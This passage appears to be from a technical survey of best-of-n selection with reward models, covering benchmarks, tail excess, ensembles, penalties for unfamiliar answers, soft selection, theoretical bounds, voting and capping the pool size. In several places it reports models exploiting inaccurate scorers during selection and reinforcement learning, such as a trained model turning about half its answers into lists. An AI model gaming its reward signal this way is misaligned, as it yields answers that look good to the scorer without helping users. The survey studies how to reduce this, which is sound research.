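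To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. The prompts came from seven existing benchmarks for mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with its average best-of-16 result. The RewardBench 2 questions about factual accuracy predicted the results best.

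This correlation compares scorers with each other, so it avoids the problem Landesberg found in correlations across answers. It is good evidence that RewardBench 2 can separate strong reward models from weak ones for pools of 16, but weaker evidence that it can separate the top few. The 113 models had a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Malik and colleagues also found that other reward-model benchmarks correlated well with best-of-n results.

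*RM-Bench* (2024) similarly reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark brought larger best-of-n gains in coding and mathematics. The link was much weaker for personal preferences, where the better answer depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks of such preferences ranked reward models with how the models ranked by best-of-n results, and found rank correlations of only 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26. These estimates are probably rough, because all the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it compared only six reward models.

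A scorer that does well on one benchmark can also recover much less of the possible gain on another. In Landesberg's tests with four candidates per prompt, LLM judging recovered 87% of the possible gain on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2 but 32% on 512 math problems from PPE. The wrong answers in RewardBench 2 are often wrong by design, while those in PPE are a model's ordinary mistakes.

Two benchmarks from 2024 come closer to actual selection. RMB, by Zhou and colleagues, includes tests with more than two candidates and uses human or model preferences to decide which is better. PPE, by Frick and colleagues, supplied the answers that Gui and colleagues used for their 65 combinations of task and reward model. A team can score these answers with a new reward model and calculate that model's whole curve up to n = 32 without generating or labeling anything, but the curve applies only to the four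 generators in the dataset.

### Tail excess and ordinary accuracy

Gui and colleagues also propose a single number for the top of the ranking, which they call tail excess. It is the average true quality of the top-scored answers minus the average of all answers to the same prompts:

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 Q(u)\,du \;-\; \int_0^1 Q(u)\,du.$$

Here τ is the score quantile where the top group begins. With τ = 0.875, the group is the top eighth, or four answers out of 32. A negative result means the answers in the top group are worse on average than answers picked at random. Tail excess is a form of top-of-pool precision, and like best-of-n it depends only on the order of the scores.

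The tail excess can change sign depending on how much of the top of the ranking it covers. For the scorer that ranks everything correctly except that it puts the worst hundredth of answers on top, the top tenth of the ranking has an average quality of 0.86 and a tail excess of +0.36, but the top hundredth has a tail excess of −0.495. The top-tenth figure is of little use for predicting best-of-256, which returns answers with an average quality of 0.08 with this scorer. As a rough guide, the top fraction d is informative about pools of around 1/d candidates, so the top eighth suits n = 8.

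A positive tail excess also does not show that more samples will help, because quality may fall toward the very top and still be above average. The full curve is better for choosing a pool size, while tail excess is more useful as a warning.

To see how well the warning works, Gui and colleagues split the PPE prompts for each of the 65 combinations into two halves. They calculated tail excess on one half and checked on the other whether a smaller pool than 32 would have given better answers. Swapping the halves made 130 tests, and a smaller pool clearly helped in nine of them. They then compared how well different measures picked out those nine:

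| Measure | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.057 |

AUROC here is the chance that a measure gives a higher risk score to a test where a smaller pool helped than to one where it did not. Average precision is stricter when few tests benefit from a smaller pool, because it falls quickly if false alarms rank among the riskiest tests. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.07.

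Tail excess did slightly better than pairwise accuracy on both, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Gui and colleagues acknowledge this and present tail excess as an addition to ranking measures, not a replacement. These results are evidence against discarding whole-range measures. A scorer can in theory rank 97% of pairs correctly and still return the worst candidate, but these 13 reward models did not behave like that. The ones that failed at the top on MBPP+ also ranked pairs poorly overall.

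Low pairwise accuracy on a team's own candidates is therefore a good reason to reject a scorer. High pairwise accuracy is more reassuring for pools of up to 32 candidates, the largest these tests covered, than for pools of thousands. Tail excess for groups of different widths indicates the pool size at which problems would start, which pairwise accuracy does not.

The spread of the highest scores requires no labels to measure, but it was not a useful warning that a scorer ranks the top candidates poorly. Widely spread high scores can come from correct answers as easily as from wrong ones, and a team cannot tell which without checking some of the top-scored answers.

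### Training and data filtering need other measures

A scorer that works well for best-of-n may work poorly for other tasks. A perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n, because the highest-scored candidate in any pool is the best one.

Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. It raises the probability of answers that score above the model's average, so if all the likely answers get nearly the same score, each training step has little effect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time to reach a given improvement is at least proportional to

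$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is over the model's own answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. Moving all the scores closer together without changing their order would have no effect on best-of-n.

The experiments with Pythia-2.8B confirmed this. One scorer ranked every pair correctly but its scores had little variance, and true quality rose much more slowly with it than with scorers that ranked only 59% to 66% of Pythia's pairs correctly. Across the scorers, improvement after the first pass through the training data correlated at 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with pairwise accuracy on Pythia's answers. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because quality can start to fall when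 a model exploits an inaccurate scorer.

Similarly, Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-16 results well, but among the 17 reward models they used for reinforcement learning, those with decent scores generally led to about equally good results. The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the one being trained, or trained on different kinds of prompts. These often did badly even with top scores.

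Filtering training data needs another measure because it compares answers to different prompts. For example, a developer may want to keep the best 30% of all the answers in a dataset. Adding 10 points to every score for one prompt doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it can move that prompt's answers into the selected set and push others out. The usual training loss for reward models uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it does nothing to make scores comparable across prompts.

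In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. With each of six reward models, the selected answers had an average helpfulness rating between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

They then estimated each prompt's average score from 12 other answers and subtracted it. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, so best-of-n would have returned the same answers. But the average rating of the selected set fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because the prompt averages had helped identify which prompts had better answers. The same kind of information inflated the overall correlation in Landesberg's test.

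Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. The version without it had slightly higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% compared with 75.3%, but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower. It is still unclear whether such differences matter for the final model. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned a model on data filtered with and without the prompt averages and found no difference.

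## Ways to make selection more reliable at the top

If a scorer ranks the top candidates unreliably, a team can try to make it better at telling strong candidates apart. The team can also keep the scorer and either change the selection rule so that a single very high score counts for less, or draw fewer candidates.

### Teaching the scorer to separate strong answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for concentrating on strong answers. It studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for high scores and penalizes it for KL divergence from its original behavior. The best possible trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

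Their theorem measures true quality as the share of the model's answers that a given answer beats, so that it runs evenly from 0 to 1. It assumes that the scorer may shuffle these values among the answers but doesn't change how they are distributed. The KL divergence then depends only on β, whatever mistakes the scorer makes, and the trained model's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 Q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)},$$

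where Q(u) is again the true quality of answers at score quantile u. This is the best-of-n identity with a different weight, and the two weights are close. With β = 0.1, the trained model draws 63% of its answers from the top tenth of scores, while best-of-10 draws 65%. In both cases, an error near the top costs far more than the same error lower down.

The theorem does not account for ordinary noise. It assumes the score is a fixed function of quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score.

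Zhang and colleagues used the formula to compare several kinds of scoring error. When the scorer reversed the order of the best answers, results looked acceptable at a small divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. When it ranked only the best tenth correctly, results approached the optimum at a moderate divergence. If a scorer puts the best tenth on top in the right order and reverses the rest, the formula gives an average quality of 0.64 at a divergence of 1.3, compared with 0.90 for a perfect scorer. At a divergence of 2.9, the averages are 0.97 and 0.98. When the scorer ranked the best 40% correctly, even the worst case they examined was close to optimal.

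They built such a scorer from rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against them. Under a first-draft rubric, excellent answers and merely good ones often tie because they meet the same criteria.

They refined each rubric in rounds:

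1. Score a set of answers from other models with the current rubric.
2. Take the two highest-scored answers.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them, and add that difference to the rubric.

In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the refinement added a criterion for mentioning that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, counting ties as errors.

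| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one pair of stronger answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four pairs of stronger answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
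| Same, from a more varied set of models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Moving from a pair of good answers to a pair of stronger ones improved agreement on strong answers and slightly worsened it on weaker ones, yet the trained model won more often, which fits the theorem. The last row fits less well because agreement on strong answers fell slightly while the win rates rose, though a difference that small could be chance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the win rates mainly measure agreement with GPT-4.1. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, the score rose from 0.30 with the first-draft rubrics to 0.35 with the last version.

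All these tests involve training rather than reranking candidates. The mathematics also applies to best-of-n, but the recipe applies only in part, because it needs answers from stronger models to every prompt. A team that had those answers to a user's question could return one of them. A team could instead refine a rubric using its own two top-scored candidates, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

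### Shortlisting a few finalists

Using two scorers can also sharpen distinctions at the top. A fast scorer picks k finalists from the pool, and a slower, better judge compares only those, as the Nemotron mathematics system does with its three final proofs. The quality lost compared with perfect selection is then the gap between the best candidate in the pool and the best finalist, plus the gap between the best finalist and the one the judge picks.

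When answers are either right or wrong, the system can't be right more often than its shortlist contains a correct answer, a rate usually called recall. In the earlier example, a model is right 30% of the time and the scorer ranks 1% of wrong answers above everything else. Best-of-n then fails if the pool contains even one overrated answer, but a shortlist of four fails only if overrated answers fill all four places.

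| n | Accuracy of best-of-n | Four finalists include a correct answer | Eight finalists include a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 99.9% | practically always |
| 256 | 17% | 89% | 99.9% |

These figures assume independent draws and a second judge that always picks a correct finalist when there is one. If the judge overrates the same wrong answers as the first scorer, accuracy stays at 64% and 17%. A second judge is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first scorer, for example by running code that the first scorer only read. It also has to judge the finalists more accurately than the first scorer does. A team should check this, because direct comparisons in Landesberg's pools of four recovered no more than separate scores did.

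A shortlist can only include answers that the model produced. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, made correct answers more likely to appear by varying the prompt between samples. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4o mini produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 82% of tasks with a fixed prompt and for 90% when each prompt included a different piece of problem-solving advice. These figures don't measure whether a scorer would pick out the correct program. Varied prompts may also produce new kinds of answers that the scorer overrates.

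### Ensembles and the errors their members share

The oldest remedy for overrated candidates is to score each answer with several reward models. In Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, five small reward models learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

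- The average of the five.
- The lowest of the five, so that an answer needs a good score from every member.
- The average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes answers that the members disagree about.

As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for true quality. Pools held up to 12,500 answers. With clean training labels, all three rules ended about 30% higher in quality than a single reward model did on average. When a quarter of the labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement, the gain was as much as 75%. Quality never fell with the second and third rules, but it still fell with the plain average when the labels were noisy, because one member's very high score can raise an answer's average enough for it to be selected. Using five models takes five times as much scoring, and all five have to be trained.

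Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less favorable results in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference data. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter reward models varied by less than a percentage point. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different top candidates from pools of 16 more than half the time.

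An ensemble can use this disagreement. In the summary task, with pools of up to 64 answers, those chosen by a single reward model beat the unaided model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences made these judgments, so it may have shared some of the members' mistakes. A separate judge, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models.

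But some errors remained with every method of combining scores. In one best-of-n example, all the reward models in the ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble for reinforcement learning, about half of the trained model's answers became lists, a format found in only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. They suggest that reward models disagree about borderline answers but can all be wrong in the same direction about answers unlike any in their training data. A large pool of candidates is likely to contain such answers.

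In the model with normal noise, averaging several scorers helps less when they share errors. Suppose each of five scorers has a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, so that each alone would recover 70% of the possible gain. If their errors are independent, their average recovers 91%. If half of each scorer's error variance is common to all five, the average recovers 78%, and adding more scorers of the same kind cannot raise that above 81%.

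More recent work tries to find the right weight for each scorer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tunes the weights on a small set of labeled answers and reports that the calibrated ensemble keeps improving with more samples. Khattar and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to best-of-n for robot actions, using a verifier that adds a safety score to a task-progress score. In one group of tasks, with 75 candidate actions at each step, new weights raised the share of tasks completed safely from 70% to 86%. Across all the held-out tasks with the same kind of verifier error, the share rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and with another kind of error the new weights made results worse.

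### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If scorers go wrong mainly on unusual answers, a selection rule can mark such answers down. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this with a second, smaller network. The network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only typical answers from the language model. When it later meets an unusual answer, its prediction tends to be poor, and the size of the error measures how unfamiliar the answer is. The system then selects the answer with the highest value of

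$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network takes prompts but no labels, and computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the score.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open reward model called OASST, and pools of up to 512. The second network saw only GSM8K prompts in training. The table gives accuracy at the best pool size and then at n = 512:

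| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical answer worked best. This favors the penalty, but it also shows how poor the reward model was on harder questions. At n = 512, its top-ranked answer on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was correct less than 2% of the time.

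Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt required each answer to end with its number after a particular marker. In the paper's main example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the marker, while the penalty favored a short, correct answer that had it. A simple format check might have removed some of the same failures.

The penalty also needs careful tuning. A larger network that reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately made selection worse, because it also reproduced them accurately for unusual answers. The penalty also doesn't distinguish unusual mistakes from unusually good answers. This hardly matters for routine arithmetic, but an excellent proof may look very different from the model's typical output.

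### Choosing softly among high scores

Best-of-n always returns the top-scored candidate. Soft best-of-n instead draws the winner at random, with higher-scored candidates more likely to win:

$$P(\text{candidate } i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Unlike best-of-n, the rule uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so a team has to put them on a consistent scale first. The rule needs no extra samples or scoring.

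Soft selection reduces the loss from scorer errors but gives up some quality when the scorer is right. In the sweater example, the scorer rated the hot wash too high, at 0.88, and the safe home remedy at 0.81, so best-of-n returns the hot wash every time. With λ = 10, soft selection returns the hot wash 63% of the time and the home remedy 31%. But when the scorer correctly gives the hot wash 0.52, soft selection still returns something other than the best answer 19% of the time.

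Khalaf and colleagues tested this trade with 60,000 answers to one prompt and a scorer that was perfect except in its top 5%, where better answers got lower scores. With the best value of λ, soft selection gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. In a second test, with small reward models trained on noisy labels, a suitable λ kept quality at its peak where it would have declined under best-of-n. When the scorer was misleading at every pool size, the best value was λ = 0, which ignores the scores. Khalaf and colleagues later reported gains on GPQA and MMLU-Pro with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

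They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one to get the pool size, and then runs ordinary best-of-n. Its results are almost the same as those of the ideal trained model in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. At the same average score, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson allows finer control than best-of-n because its average pool size can be a fraction, such as 6.3, while n must be a whole number. It does not by itself protect against overrated answers. In the experiments, quality rose and fell with the average pool size much as it did for best-of-n.

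How much soft selection helps depends on the scorer. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) reranked up to 256 answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. With a weak reward model, best-of-n returned more harmful answers as the pool became large, and soft selection reduced the damage. With a strong one, best-of-n did not get worse in this way, so soft selection had no such damage to reduce. Their theory is consistent with these results. Their upper limit on best-of-n's loss depends on the scorer's largest error on any answer, whereas the limit for soft selection depends on an average over errors plus a penalty for being soft. If the scorer makes no errors, best-of-n has the better limit. These are worst-case limits, so a lower one does not prove that a method does better on a given task.

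In the robot experiments, the researchers put deliberate errors into the simulator that scored candidate actions. With 75 candidates per step, the results were:

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Episodes with a safety violation, best-of-75 | Episodes with a safety violation, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
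| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

A robot that took the first action it sampled completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The figures for soft selection are slightly overstated, because they use the best of four settings for each row, and the best setting was different every time. Best-of-75 with an error-free simulator completed only 49.8% of tasks safely, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty simulators. The verifier looks only five steps ahead, so even its error-free score predicts task completion imperfectly. Soft selection may help with that as well as with the added errors.

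Filtering out candidates that the verifier predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem either. In a replay of saved decisions with noisy object positions, a rule that accepted only actions the verifier predicted to be safe still picked unsafe ones 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. A rule that relies only on the verifier's predictions cannot remove an unsafe action that the verifier rates as safe.

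### Is best-of-n itself at fault?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues argued that taking the top score is itself a bad rule. They assume that the only thing known about the scorer's accuracy is its average squared error, ε², over the model's own answers.

Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. If a scorer's average squared error is ε², the average squared error among winners can therefore be as large as nε², and the winner's score can be too high by as much as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ on average. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this average overestimate can reach 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.4 at n = 64. A scorer that makes small errors everywhere and one that is completely wrong about one answer in 400 can both have ε = 0.05, but best-of-n may fail badly only with the second.

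A small n limits this damage but may miss the good answers. Let C be the factor by which selection would have to raise the probability of the ideal answers, so that C is 10 if they make up a tenth of the model's output. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss best-of-n can guarantee, even with the best choice of n, is about

$$(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3},$$

while the best guarantee any method could give is about

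$$(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}.$$

If Cε² is 0.001, these are 0.1 and 0.03.

They also propose a pessimistic rule that achieves the better guarantee. It never selects answers that score below a threshold, and above the threshold an answer's probability rises linearly with its score. They implement the rule with a form of rejection sampling. Because the rule does not concentrate on the highest scores, its guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows.

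In practice, however, *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that the rule keeps results from declining but, for most combinations of model and scorer, struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The paper's explanation is that the rule restrains all departures from the model's usual answers equally, including real improvements. Adam Block is an author of both papers, so this criticism does not come from a rival group.

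Sriraman and Block reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n in 2026 by changing both assumptions. They use the share ε of misordered answer pairs in place of squared error, and win rate in place of average quality. A perfect scorer's win rate is n/(n + 1), so their limit of nε on the harm from mistakes guarantees a win rate of at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - n\varepsilon.$$

The guaranteed win rate is highest when n is about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the scorer gets 1% of pairs wrong, n should be about nine, which guarantees a win rate of 81%. If it gets 0.1% wrong, n should be about 31, and the guarantee rises to 94%. They prove that no other sample-and-score method can guarantee much more than best-of-n with n chosen this way.

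The two results don't contradict each other, because they define ε and success differently. Under Huang and colleagues' assumptions, one disastrous answer can lower quality by as much as the scale allows, while under Sriraman and Block's it only loses a comparison. Someone choosing among chatbot replies may find win rate the more natural measure, and someone worried about rare harmful answers has more reason to accept Huang and colleagues' more pessimistic analysis. In both papers, the guarantee for best-of-n gets worse once n is too large for the scorer's error.

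The guarantees are also much more conservative than experimental results, because they assume worst-case errors and real errors are usually less harmful. Under Sriraman and Block's bound, the best pool size for a scorer that gets a quarter of pairs wrong is one, yet many reward models of about that accuracy improve results with pools of 16 or more.

### Adding up agreement among the answers

When final answers can be compared, as numbers in mathematics can, selection can also use how many candidates reach the same answer, which best-of-n ignores. A majority vote returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

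Suppose 19 of 64 candidates reach the correct answer, each with a score of 0.8, and one wrong candidate scores 0.99. Best-of-n returns the wrong one. A weighted vote adds up the scores of candidates that share an answer, so the correct answer gets 15.2, and the wrong answer can win only if many other candidates also reach it.

On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the methods compare as follows with 32 samples per problem:

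| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 60.8% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Weighted vote | 68.8% |

Choosing answers by the scorer alone did worse than using no scorer, but weighting the vote by its scores did better than plain voting. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the gain from weighting is less than one problem and could easily be chance. The gap between best-of-n and the weighted vote is larger, at eight points, but that is still only two or three problems.

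Best-of-Majority, another hybrid, discards final answers that appear rarely among the samples and then picks from the rest by score. Cobbe and colleagues used the opposite order on GSM8K, first selecting the top-scored solutions and then voting among them.

Majority voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model makes the same mistake in 40% of its answers and is right in 30%, a larger pool makes the vote more certain to be wrong, whereas a good scorer could still pick a correct answer. Weighting votes by score fixes this only if the correct answer's average score is more than a third higher than the mistake's. Wang and colleagues also found that varying the prompts helped their systems produce a correct answer at least once but did not necessarily help a majority vote, since additional correct answers change the result only if they make the correct answer the most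 common one. Voting also doesn't work for essays or conversations, where no two candidates are the same.

### Capping the pool size

The easiest remedy is to sample fewer candidates, keeping the same scorer and selection rule. A team can use labeled answers to held-out prompts to estimate how quality changes with n, then choose the n with the best result. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule is designed to find such a point from the scores alone, but without labels it often stops too late.

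Khalaf and colleagues automate the choice with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It converts each score to a quantile and looks for the n at which a slightly larger pool would neither help nor hurt:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The left side is the rate at which V(n), the average quality of the selected answer, changes with n. The same algorithm can set λ for soft selection or the average pool size for best-of-Poisson. It needs only scores paired with true quality, and a team can run it once before deployment.

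HedgeTune relies on the curve having a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but that is too general. Gui and colleagues' result guarantees it only if Q itself turns at most once. Suppose answers are good between quantiles 0.5 and 0.9 and above 0.999, and worthless elsewhere. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 61% of the time at n = 3, 7% at n = 30 and 63% at n = 1,000. An algorithm that looks for one turning point could stop at the bottom of the dip. Plotting the whole curve avoids this and takes no more data.

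Capping n helps only when performance would otherwise decline at larger n. Gui and colleagues found a clear decline in only nine of 130 cases in their split-half tests. When there is a decline, the gain from a cap can be large, up to 17.1 points among the reward models that failed on MBPP+, though that figure is somewhat optimistic because the same data were used to choose the best n and to measure the gain.

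On the mathematics benchmarks with normal input, by contrast, capping n would have barely improved accuracy but would have saved a lot of computation. For the two curves that peaked at n = 12, stopping there would have cut sampling by 95% compared with n = 256.

A cap also applies only to the system that produced the labels, so a team that changes its generator or scorer needs a new cap.
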